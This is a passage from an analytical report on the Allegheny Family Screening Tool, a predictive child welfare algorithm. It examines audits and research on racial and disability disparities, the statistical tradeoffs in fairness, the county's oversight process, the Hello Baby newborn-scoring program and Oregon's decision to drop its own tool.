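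The county replied in an unsigned statement on 31 January 2018. By Eubanks's account, it denied that the tool targets poor families and that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation. The second denial was weak, because the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said on a web page that when a score met the mandatory threshold, "the allegations in a call must be investigated". Eubanks reasonably answered that an investigation is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it.

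On poverty, Eubanks read the statement as implying that using public services raised the scores of 55 percent of families, and she took this as an admission that most families did worse for having used them. The county may have meant it as a defence, since a record of services must have lowered the scores of the other 45 percent or left them unchanged. (A variable with a negative weight can lower a score.) The figure can't settle the matter because it doesn't show how much the scores changed.

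Eubanks couldn't check, because the county and the designers had refused to give her the model's weights. The county later gave weights to the ACLU's auditors, along with its data on referrals from 2010 to 2014. The ACLU found that 97 percent of referred households with a Black member, and 80 percent of other referred households, had at least one marker for past eligibility for public benefits. The professional family with no such record, which appears in most versions of this argument, is therefore uncommon among the families the model ranks, and the model mostly compares families that have qualified for benefits with one another.

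That somewhat weakens Eubanks's complaint. But 20% of non-Black households have no benefits record, compared with only 3% of Black households, so any advantage from staying out of public databases is partly a racial one. Dropping the benefits data from version 2 didn't remove this advantage, because the jail, probation and behavioral health records that stayed in the model also come from public agencies.

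Poverty can also add to a family's record over time. A letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) pointed out that a family reported because it is poor will probably be reported again if it is still poor a year later. Each new report adds to the history used to calculate the next score.

The county has considered collecting more data as a remedy. Erin Dalton, by then the director of the county agency, said in an Associated Press story that she was thinking of adding private insurance records to learn more about middle- and upper-income families (republished by the Pulitzer Center as *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). This would make the scores more even-handed, but only by subjecting better-off families to the surveillance that Eubanks objects to for poor ones.

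Screeners may correct for some of the bias. According to the ACLU, some disregarded a high score when they thought the family's poverty was the main reason for it, though they had to guess because the screen doesn't show the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues worried that staff might instead add bias by overriding the tool more or less readily depending on a family's wealth. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found no evidence that teams screened in children at different rates by socioeconomic status. This is mildly reassuring about staff decisions, but it comes from another county and offers little evidence about the scores.

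### What the tool would have done without staff

The best-known figures on race come from a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team estimated what would have happened from August 2016 to May 2018 if the tool had made the screening decisions alone. Their first analysis, published in 2022, found a racial gap in screening rates of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 percentage points for staff who could see the score. It also found that staff were less accurate than the tool.

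The county agency then told the researchers that they had used the wrong files. The children's identification numbers contained errors, and the county had a better marker for families with open cases, who should have been excluded from the comparison. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated every calculation with new data from the county.

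| Children on GPS referrals | First analysis | Rerun with the county's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would have screened in | 71.0% of Black, 51.0% of White | 67.9% of Black, 50.0% of White |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool screened in | 61.8% of Black, 52.8% of White | 50.2% of Black, 43.1% of White |
| Racial gap, staff with the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
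| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The gaps remained in the rerun, but the finding about accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. They also doubt that the question is fair, because accuracy is measured by the outcomes the tool predicts, which screeners are not trying to predict.

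The tool-alone figures are based on a rule that nobody at the county had proposed, which is to investigate every child in the tool's high-risk category, a much larger group than the mandatory screen-ins. In the corrected data this category included 58 percent of children, while staff investigated about 47 percent of the Black and White children. Some of the tool's larger gap could therefore come from investigating more families, but probably not much of it. Even a rule that covered only the mandatory screen-ins, 26 percent of children, would have included 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children, a gap of 11.7 points. A rule set to match the staff's rate would very likely have had a wider gap than the staff did.

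Dalton called the comparison a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool. She was right that no family experienced the 20-point gap, because the tool has never decided alone. But the county did not dispute the researchers' figures, and it did use the mandatory threshold. About a third of Black children and a fifth of White children met that threshold under the recalculated scores, which correct for the database fault and so sometimes differ from the scores staff saw.

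The Associated Press made the flagging of Black children the main finding of its story. It also reported that the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others. The researchers' main finding, that staff had reduced the disparity, appeared much further down in the story. In May 2022 the researchers published a response, which the county's web page describes as addressing inaccuracies in the AP's account of their work.

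The change in the racial gap after the tool was introduced gave little support to either its critics or its defenders. In the corrected data, staff screened in 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of White children before the tool, a gap of 7.8 points, and the gap afterwards was 7.1 points. An unpublished analysis by the designers, which the county gave to the AP, also found no statistically significant effect on the disparity. The 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed by about a third, but it covered more years and counted referrals instead of children.

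Staff could make the disparity worse by following high scores for Black children and overriding them for White ones, as researchers have seen in other fields. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such difference at the Allegheny hotline. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that access to the score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children. They suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If that is right, a low score can help a family.

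### The ACLU audit

The Carnegie Mellon team had studied version 1, whose displayed score partly reflected the chance of another call to the hotline. Eubanks told NPR that people report Black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as White families, so some of the gap might have disappeared when the county stopped predicting calls. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, at the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined a later model that predicts only removal. They applied the weights of the model in use in July 2021, a slightly updated version 2, to referrals from 2010 to 2014, years before the tool existed. Their results therefore show how it would have scored those families.

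The high-risk protocol would have covered 33 percent of households with a Black member and 20 percent of other households. These shares are almost the same as in the Carnegie Mellon data, although that study counted children rather than households. Version 1's mandatory flag also used only the removal score, so the similarity isn't surprising.

The auditors traced part of the disparity to the rule that a household gets the score of its highest-scoring child. When they gave each child a separate score, Black and non-Black families appeared in similar proportions at every score except 1 and 20. The household rule raised scores for everyone, but more for Black households. Family size doesn't explain the difference, since Black households scored higher than non-Black households with the same number of children.

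The audit gives an example of siblings aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The county has labelled the five-year-old as the alleged victim, but the screener sees a high-risk notice for the whole family. Showing only the alleged victim's score would avoid that, but it could hide a real danger to the 15-year-old, and county staff have to assess every child on a referral anyway. Showing all three scores looks better than either option. It would remove nothing from the model, and the screener would see that the high score belonged to a teenager who may not have been the subject of the call.

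The household rule also affects the tool's measured performance. The designers mostly reported results for individual children. When the auditors measured performance by household, as staff use the tool, they sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate for removal and larger racial differences.

Their other main criticism was of what they call "ever-in" variables, which mark a person for having ever been in a county system. Someone who was on juvenile probation at 15 still has the mark as a parent at 35. Black households have these marks much more often.

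| Share of referred households, 2010 to 2014 | With a Black member | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone was ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone was ever eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Flagged, where the referral lists five or more people | 47.4% | 30% |

The auditors then retrained the model without some of the data. Their baseline had an AUC of 0.739, a little below the 0.76 the designers reported. Removing either all the juvenile probation data or the ever-in variables lowered it to 0.737. Without the probation data, the tool would have flagged over 10 percent fewer of the families with a probation record. The ACLU argues that if two models predict equally well, choosing the one that counts a teenager's probation record is a policy decision and the county should treat it as one.

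The argument is good, but the 0.002 drop in AUC is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because AUC takes no account of the threshold for flagging a family. A county official would want to know how many of the cases that end in a child's removal from home would still be flagged. Removing the ever-in variables also did little for fairness. For referrals with five or more people, it cut the racial gap in flags only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, presumably because the other records carry much of the same information.

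Even so, the designers trained the model to maximise the AUC, and the permanent marks add almost nothing to it. Marks that expire are easy to imagine, since version 1 already had variables that looked back only 90 days or a year and a half. According to the AP, the designers also left criminal history and ZIP codes out of their Los Angeles model to meet community concerns.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023, and say that neither the county nor the designers responded. The designers did answer the AP on one point, their "rather arbitrary" statistical cut-off, which the auditors had emphasized. They said the phrase referred to their exploration of more than 800 variables over five years earlier. They added that they publish their methods and the fields they use in every place that adopts a model. They have not directly answered the finding that a simpler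 model would do about as well. In December 2023, the auditors published another article on the tool in the magazine *Logic(s)*, listed by HRDAG (2023) as *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*.

### A flag can be equally reliable and still unfair

Unequal false positive rates don't prove that a tool is biased, because they can arise even if a flag means the same thing for every group. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 referred families. In both, a court removes a child from half of the flagged families and a tenth of the unflagged ones. The tool flags 40 families in group A and 20 in group B, because more families in group A have the kind of history that tends to come before a removal.

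| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and a child removed | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged, no removal (false positives) | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged, and a child removed (false negatives) | 6 | 8 |
| Not flagged, no removal | 54 | 72 |
| Base rate of removal | 26% | 18% |
| Share of flags followed by removal | 50% | 50% |
| Families without a removal who were flagged | 20 of 74, or 27% | 10 of 82, or 12% |
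| Removals that the tool missed | 6 of 26, or 23% | 8 of 18, or 44% |

Half of the flags are right in both groups, so a supervisor looking at a flag would say the tool treats the groups alike. A parent in group A who has done nothing to lose a child would disagree, because she is more than twice as likely to be flagged needlessly as a similar parent in group B. The supervisor is dividing the false alarms by all flags, while the parent is dividing them by all families in which no child is removed. Children in group B also have reason to object, because the tool misses nearly half of the removals there, compared with under a quarter in group A.

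The quantities are tied together by an identity:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

PPV is the positive predictive value. For group A, the formula gives (0.26 ÷ 0.74) × 1 × (20 ÷ 26), or 27 percent. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, however good the model is, unless every flag is right or the tool catches nothing. With these base rates, group A's false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high as group B's.

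The county could equalise the false positive rates by setting a threshold for group A high enough to cut the false alarms there from 20 to 9. If half the flags were still right, the tool would flag only 18 families in group A and miss 17 of the 26 removals, instead of 6. A higher threshold would probably make the remaining flags somewhat more reliable, so the tool might miss fewer than 17, but flagged families would then no longer have the same chance of removal in both groups.

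Removal rates in Allegheny differ by race. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool was introduced, foster placement was nearly twice as common after CPS referrals of Black children as after referrals of White children. So false positive rates would probably differ somewhat even if the score were equally reliable for both groups.

That explains a difference but doesn't justify it, because the base rate measures how often children are removed, not how often they are harmed. Suppose caseworkers are quicker to separate families in group A, and 6 of the 20 "correct" flags there are for families they would have left together in group B. By group B's standard, only 14 of the 40 flags in group A are correct, or 35 percent. The county's records would still show 50 percent in both groups, so a test of equal reliability can't detect this kind of bias. The ACLU makes a related point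 and says its own error rates are not meant to show whether the tool is fair.

### Disability

Records of disability enter the score through publicly funded mental health and drug treatment services, and at times through benefits data. Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, reported that the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to people with disabilities. The model that the ACLU audited had three behavioral health variables: whether the alleged victim had any behavioral health record, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how many days had passed since a parent last used behavioral health services. According to the audit, Version 3 brought diagnoses back.

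The auditors found children whose data were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health marker. Those with the marker scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to the flag threshold of 18, or from 11 to 14, which is too high for the low-risk protocol. The auditors don't report how often either happened. Removing all behavioral health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

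The county defends the data as predictive, and told the AP it was no surprise that parents with disabilities might need more support and services. It uses the benefit payments partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, according to *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, another AP story, republished by Youth Today. That justifies recording a child's disability but not a parent's. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the AP there is no evidence that people with disabilities harm their children at higher rates, though they are over-represented in the system.

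If LaLiberte is right, a parent's disability could still predict removal, because agencies and courts are more willing to take these parents' children. According to a 2012 federal report, parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. The Justice Department (2024) found disability discrimination at Arizona's child welfare agency, and said that in one mother's case the agency's concerns "were based on stereotypes and speculation". The Arizona finding didn't involve an algorithm, but a model trained on removals like that one would build the stereotype into its scores.

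Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's designers, gave the fullest reply to this complaint in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments*. She wrote that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, on paper or computerised, includes parents' mental health and substance use, and that the tool is "advisory only". Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, answers that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids state and local governments to use screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. If both are right, the paper assessments have the same legal problem.

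In practice, though, a screener who opens the file can see that a father's depression responded to treatment ten years ago, while the tool's mental illness marker for an alleged perpetrator is the same whether the illness was recent or long past. Calling the flag "advisory only" also understates its influence, since only a supervisor can override it.

Because the records come from treatment, they include parents who sought help but not those who went without it. Dalton opposes telling parents their scores because she fears it would discourage them from using services. Her fear is reasonable, but it is as much an argument against using these variables as against disclosing the scores.

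After the AP's 2022 story, several people filed civil rights complaints that autumn. Two sources told Ho and Burke that attorneys in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had cited the story when urging them to file. In January 2023 the county said it had not heard from the department. By March the AP was reporting that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer who filed one of the complaints, told the ABA Journal that the investigation had formally opened in February 2023.

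The department declined to comment, and there is no public sign of a finding, a settlement or a decision to close the matter. The last substantial report on it appeared in the ABA Journal around the start of 2024. The investigation has not stopped the Allegheny County Department of Human Services from using the tool.

Frank's complaint was on behalf of the Hackneys, whose daughter refused her bottles at seven months, during a national formula shortage. Their doctor sent them to the emergency room, and the county took the baby in November 2021. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reports that they sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors on 29 February 2024, alleging that the agency took her so that a couple without disabilities could adopt her. A judge allowed that suit to proceed in 2026.

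Their case is a poor test of the tool. The county won't disclose the score, if there was one, and its staff would probably have investigated a report about a severely dehydrated baby in the hospital at any score. If the state classified the report as severe neglect, the law required them to. The two other complaints that Frank filed or helped with may be more informative, because they were for families affected by mental illness and by recovery from addiction, which the county's treatment records capture.

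## Reviewing, keeping or stopping such a tool

An agency that knows about a tool's errors can keep the tool, change what it predicts or how many families it flags, use its score for something else, or stop using it. Oregon stopped using its tool, while Allegheny has kept its hotline score and revised it several times. Allegheny has also built a second model to identify newborns whose parents might want help.

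Changing the threshold would not help Allegheny much. Even if the county flagged only the children who score 20, roughly 45 of every 100 flags would be wrong, against about 52 in the designers' test of version 2, and the rule would miss many more removals. Predicting a better target would help more, but the county's records contain no common event that is clearly harm. The county has more control over how it checks the tool and what happens after a flag.

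### How the county checked its own tool

Allegheny chose its designers by public tender, held community meetings, published its methods, commissioned an ethics review and hired outsiders to evaluate both the rollout and the effects. The county owned the code under its contract, so it could later share the weights with the ACLU's auditors. AISP's *Ethical considerations in predictive analytics* (2019), a set of slides from a data-sharing program at the University of Pennsylvania, lists most of these steps as "process non-negotiables". The first item on the list is a commitment to implement, which is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that might find poor results.

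Before the launch, county officials told The Chronicle of Social Change that the ethics review would be central to their decision, though they had not yet read it. That gave the two reviewers, whom the county describes as independent, a lot of influence. NCCPR calls that description a stretch, and a footnote in the county's own process evaluation supports the criticism. It cites a 2012 paper on predicting child maltreatment in New Zealand that one reviewer, Tim Dare, wrote with Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and others on the design team.

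The process evaluation, Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), covers the months around the launch. Two charities, Casey Family Programs and The Pittsburgh Foundation, paid for it and for the first Stanford study. The consultants interviewed 23 staff in July 2016 and a dozen people four months after the launch, half of them from the child welfare office and the rest from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. The outsiders praised the county's openness, but one worked for a foundation that the county had asked for money, and the judge said she couldn't examine the algorithm herself but trusted the people who had presented it. Hornby Zeller lists no parents among the interviewees. The county had met families with child welfare cases more than a year before the launch, but the evaluation doesn't record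 what they thought.

The consultants also surveyed the call screeners twice. Eighteen of them answered the second survey, in early 2017.

| Answer | Screeners, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Confident that the tool assesses risk accurately | 9 |
| Had seen scores that seemed inaccurate, at least occasionally | 15 |
| Expected the tool to strengthen screening | 8 |
| Expected it to make no difference | 8 |
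| Expected it to weaken screening | 2 |
| Used the score always or mostly when making a recommendation | 7 |

The 15 may have had a point, because the database fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues later studied was affecting some scores at the time, though some screeners simply disliked a score that ignored the family's current situation. Hornby Zeller Associates recommended that the county "increase user buy-in" and suggested a benchmark, such as 85 percent of screeners using the score always or almost always by March 2018. Such a benchmark measures compliance, so a screener who sensibly disregarded a faulty score would have counted against it.

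Before the launch, one administrator anticipated the over-classification problem, worrying that the mandatory threshold would send investigators to families when nothing the caller said suggested a need.

### What a parent can find out

The county gives the model's weights to people who ask for them, including people in other states, but it does not tell parents their family's score.

An appeal before the screening decision would be impractical, since screeners usually finish within an hour and the family doesn't yet know about the call. A right to check the records afterwards would be more useful, because the tool will use the same records for the next score. A father might notice at once that a jail booking in his file belongs to somebody else, while hotline staff would have no reason to suspect it. Until November 2016, the software had trouble when one person had two identification numbers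 in the county's system, and screeners told Hornby Zeller that they doubted the resulting scores.

The county also does not seem to have decided in advance what evidence would make it stop using the tool. One service provider asked Hornby Zeller's interviewers what the "disaster plan" was, meaning mainly how the project would stay open to scrutiny under different leaders.

### Parents and workers who doubted the whole idea

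In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use these tools at all, while most studies examine how to improve them. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, including 14 parents whom an agency had investigated, along with caseworkers, managers, lawyers and a former foster child. Many participants were both parents and workers.

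Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one trusted child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions. Parents expected more surveillance. One, whose child had gone into foster care, said that besides the agency, "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Workers feared that the agency would blame them if they went against a score and a child died. That fear would push them towards following high scores, whatever the official policy on overrides.

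Several participants wanted to use the data to examine the system rather than families. A director of a private agency argued that six past cases on a family's record show six occasions when the system failed to help. Others suggested software that would tell teachers and doctors when *not* to make a report, or a tool for finding bad foster homes. Some wanted no prediction at all, and preferred to give the money directly to families or abolish the child welfare system. A minority thought that models with the right data could reduce caseworkers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

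These numbers are weak evidence of opinion in Pittsburgh. Most participants lived in New York or California, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and an organization for affected parents, which would tend to attract people with grievances. The researchers also say they oppose current models. But workshop participants raised arguments that no one seems to have made in Hornby Zeller's interviews. Some who rejected scores for investigations would accept them for deciding who gets help first, a use Allegheny had already adopted.

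### Hello Baby

Allegheny launched Hello Baby, a voluntary program for the parents of newborns, in September 2020 because a hotline can't identify children whom nobody reports. In about half of the cases in which a child died or nearly died from maltreatment, nobody had called the hotline beforehand. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Update* (2023), Dalton says that even perfect decisions about reports would "miss half the opportunities to protect babies".

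The county runs a model on each newborn about six weeks after the birth, unless the parents opt out. The model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child before age three. Families in the top 5 percent get an offer from a two-person team at Healthy Start, a local nonprofit, which can help with diapers, rides to the pediatrician, a threatened eviction or drug treatment. The next group hears from a neighborhood family center, and everyone else can use a website and a phone line. Parents and doctors can also ask for the more intensive help without a score. *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (Veale, 2019), a review the county commissioned, had recommended this second route because a model misses people such as new arrivals with no local records.

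The designers tested the model on 13,155 births that they had kept out of the training data. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020), in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, give percentages that work out to roughly these counts:

| Tier | Newborns | Removed by age three | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (top 5 percent) | 662 | 132 | 530 |
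| Family Support | 3,204 | 104 | 3,100 |
| Universal | 9,289 | 8 | 9,281 |

Four in five Priority flags were wrong about removal, compared with about half of the hotline tool's flags. Yet this is the better model at ranking, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.76, and both flags catch 54 percent of removals. The difference is the base rate. Courts removed fewer than 2 percent of all newborns by age three, but a child on 21 percent of the investigated referrals. The designers point out that even a perfect model would be right about only 36 percent of the families if it had to flag 5 percent of births. (Their later paper, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, swaps the labels, calling the 20 percent "recall" and the 54 percent "precision".)

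Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *G* the good that a correct flag does and *H* the harm that a false one does. Flagging is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *H* ÷ *G* < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At the hotline *p* is 0.476, so flagging does more good than harm as long as a false alarm does less than 91 percent as much harm as a correct flag does good. In Hello Baby's Priority tier *p* is 0.20, and the limit falls to 25 percent. Hello Baby probably meets this stricter limit if a false alarm only means that a social worker offers diapers to someone who can refuse, because *H* is then close to zero. A visit from an investigator, whom a parent can't safely turn away, does much more harm. Hello Baby's designers say a false alarm is "unlikely to be harmful" to the family and that its main drawback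 is taking a place that a needier family could have used.

### Objections to scoring newborns

Most of the objections imply that *H* is larger than the designers think. The law requires the visitors to report suspected abuse, and they know that a model selected the family, though they don't know its exact score. Daro (2019), in *Hello Baby Ethical Review*, the other review the county commissioned, asked whether visitors would be less forgiving of a mother's small mistakes, or more likely to report a family that dropped out. If one false alarm in 20 led to an investigation, *H* would include a twentieth of an investigation's harm. The designers cite research finding that such effects are small, and the county trained Healthy Start's staff to avoid needless reports.

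Consent is a weaker point for the county. Parents hear about the scoring in the hospital and get a postcard a few weeks later, after which they have 20 days to opt out. Daro wrote that this kind of passive consent is appropriate only if the risk is minimal and written approval isn't practical. NCCPR replied in *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) that a box to opt in is as easy to print as a box to opt out, which seems right. NCCPR quotes the county as replying that running the model "commits clients to nothing". That is true of the services but not of the data, because the county keeps the risk classifications permanently for research.

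County policy bars child welfare staff from seeing the scores. Veale warned that an agency can start using a system built for one purpose for another, and recommended a legally binding declaration of what the scores are for. NCCPR expects this limit, like any other on the use of scores, to be dropped after the first publicized death. That has not happened, but a policy is easier to reverse than a law. Dare and Gambrill had defended the hotline tool partly because it did not score every child at birth, and according to NCCPR, California's social services department called such scoring unethical.

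The Priority tier also includes about 10 percent of non-White newborns, against 3 percent of White ones. Within the tier, courts removed 16 percent of the non-White children and 25 percent of the White children, so the flag was wrong more often for non-White families. Vaithianathan and colleagues consider this tolerable because other hardships, such as a mother's homelessness or jailing, were about equally common in both groups, and because the flag brings help. If it also brings surveillance, that will fall mostly on families already over-represented in the child welfare system.

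The designers of the hotline tool excluded mental health and drug treatment records, which critics object to using, because the county has them only for people on public insurance. But the published list of variables still includes several markers of poverty, such as public housing, federal food aid during pregnancy and whether private insurance paid for the birth.

The value of *G* is also uncertain. Allegheny County (2025) says that 1,830 high-risk families enrolled in the 2024–25 fiscal year and that the program now covers the whole county. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, compared infants born before and after the launch. Investigations and substantiated investigations fell, but foster placements, the outcome that the model predicts, did not. The fall in investigations is some evidence against the surveillance worry, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the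 program's effects from those of the pandemic or other changes. An early plan included a randomized trial with a control group of 110 babies a year, and Veale questioned the ethics of withholding help from them. Without such a trial, no one can be sure that the help works. The evaluators are from the research center Chapin Hall, where Daro also worked when she wrote her review.

### Oregon, and who still uses these tools

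Oregon drew on Allegheny's example when it built its own hotline algorithm. In May 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation of the Allegheny tool, Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that screeners would stop using the algorithm at the end of June. The AP reported that the department wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated and expected the replacement to produce fairer decisions. A spokesman said the algorithm would not work with the new screening process, but he declined to discuss the disparities.

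Without those figures, Oregon's decision is weak evidence that its algorithm was doing harm. It does show that a state can drop such a tool within weeks of deciding to. Oregon replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a family of checklists that the Allegheny designers had compared with their own model. Screeners in Oregon still sort families by answering set questions, and their false alarms are no easier to count.

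In 2022 Stapleton and colleagues listed Pennsylvania, New York, Florida, Washington, Oregon, Colorado and California as states where agencies used predictive models or were introducing them. They noted that no regulations governed how agencies could use these models. Oregon has since stopped using its model. Allegheny's hotline tool was still in service at the end of October 2026, and Los Angeles County uses its newer model to choose investigations for closer supervision. Studies published in 2026 describe risk scores in two Colorado counties and Northampton County, but they cover trials and rollouts from earlier years, so they don't show whether those agencies still use the scores. There appears to be no national register of agencies that use such tools. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it has helped other jurisdictions assess whether such tools are appropriate for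 them, but it doesn't name any.
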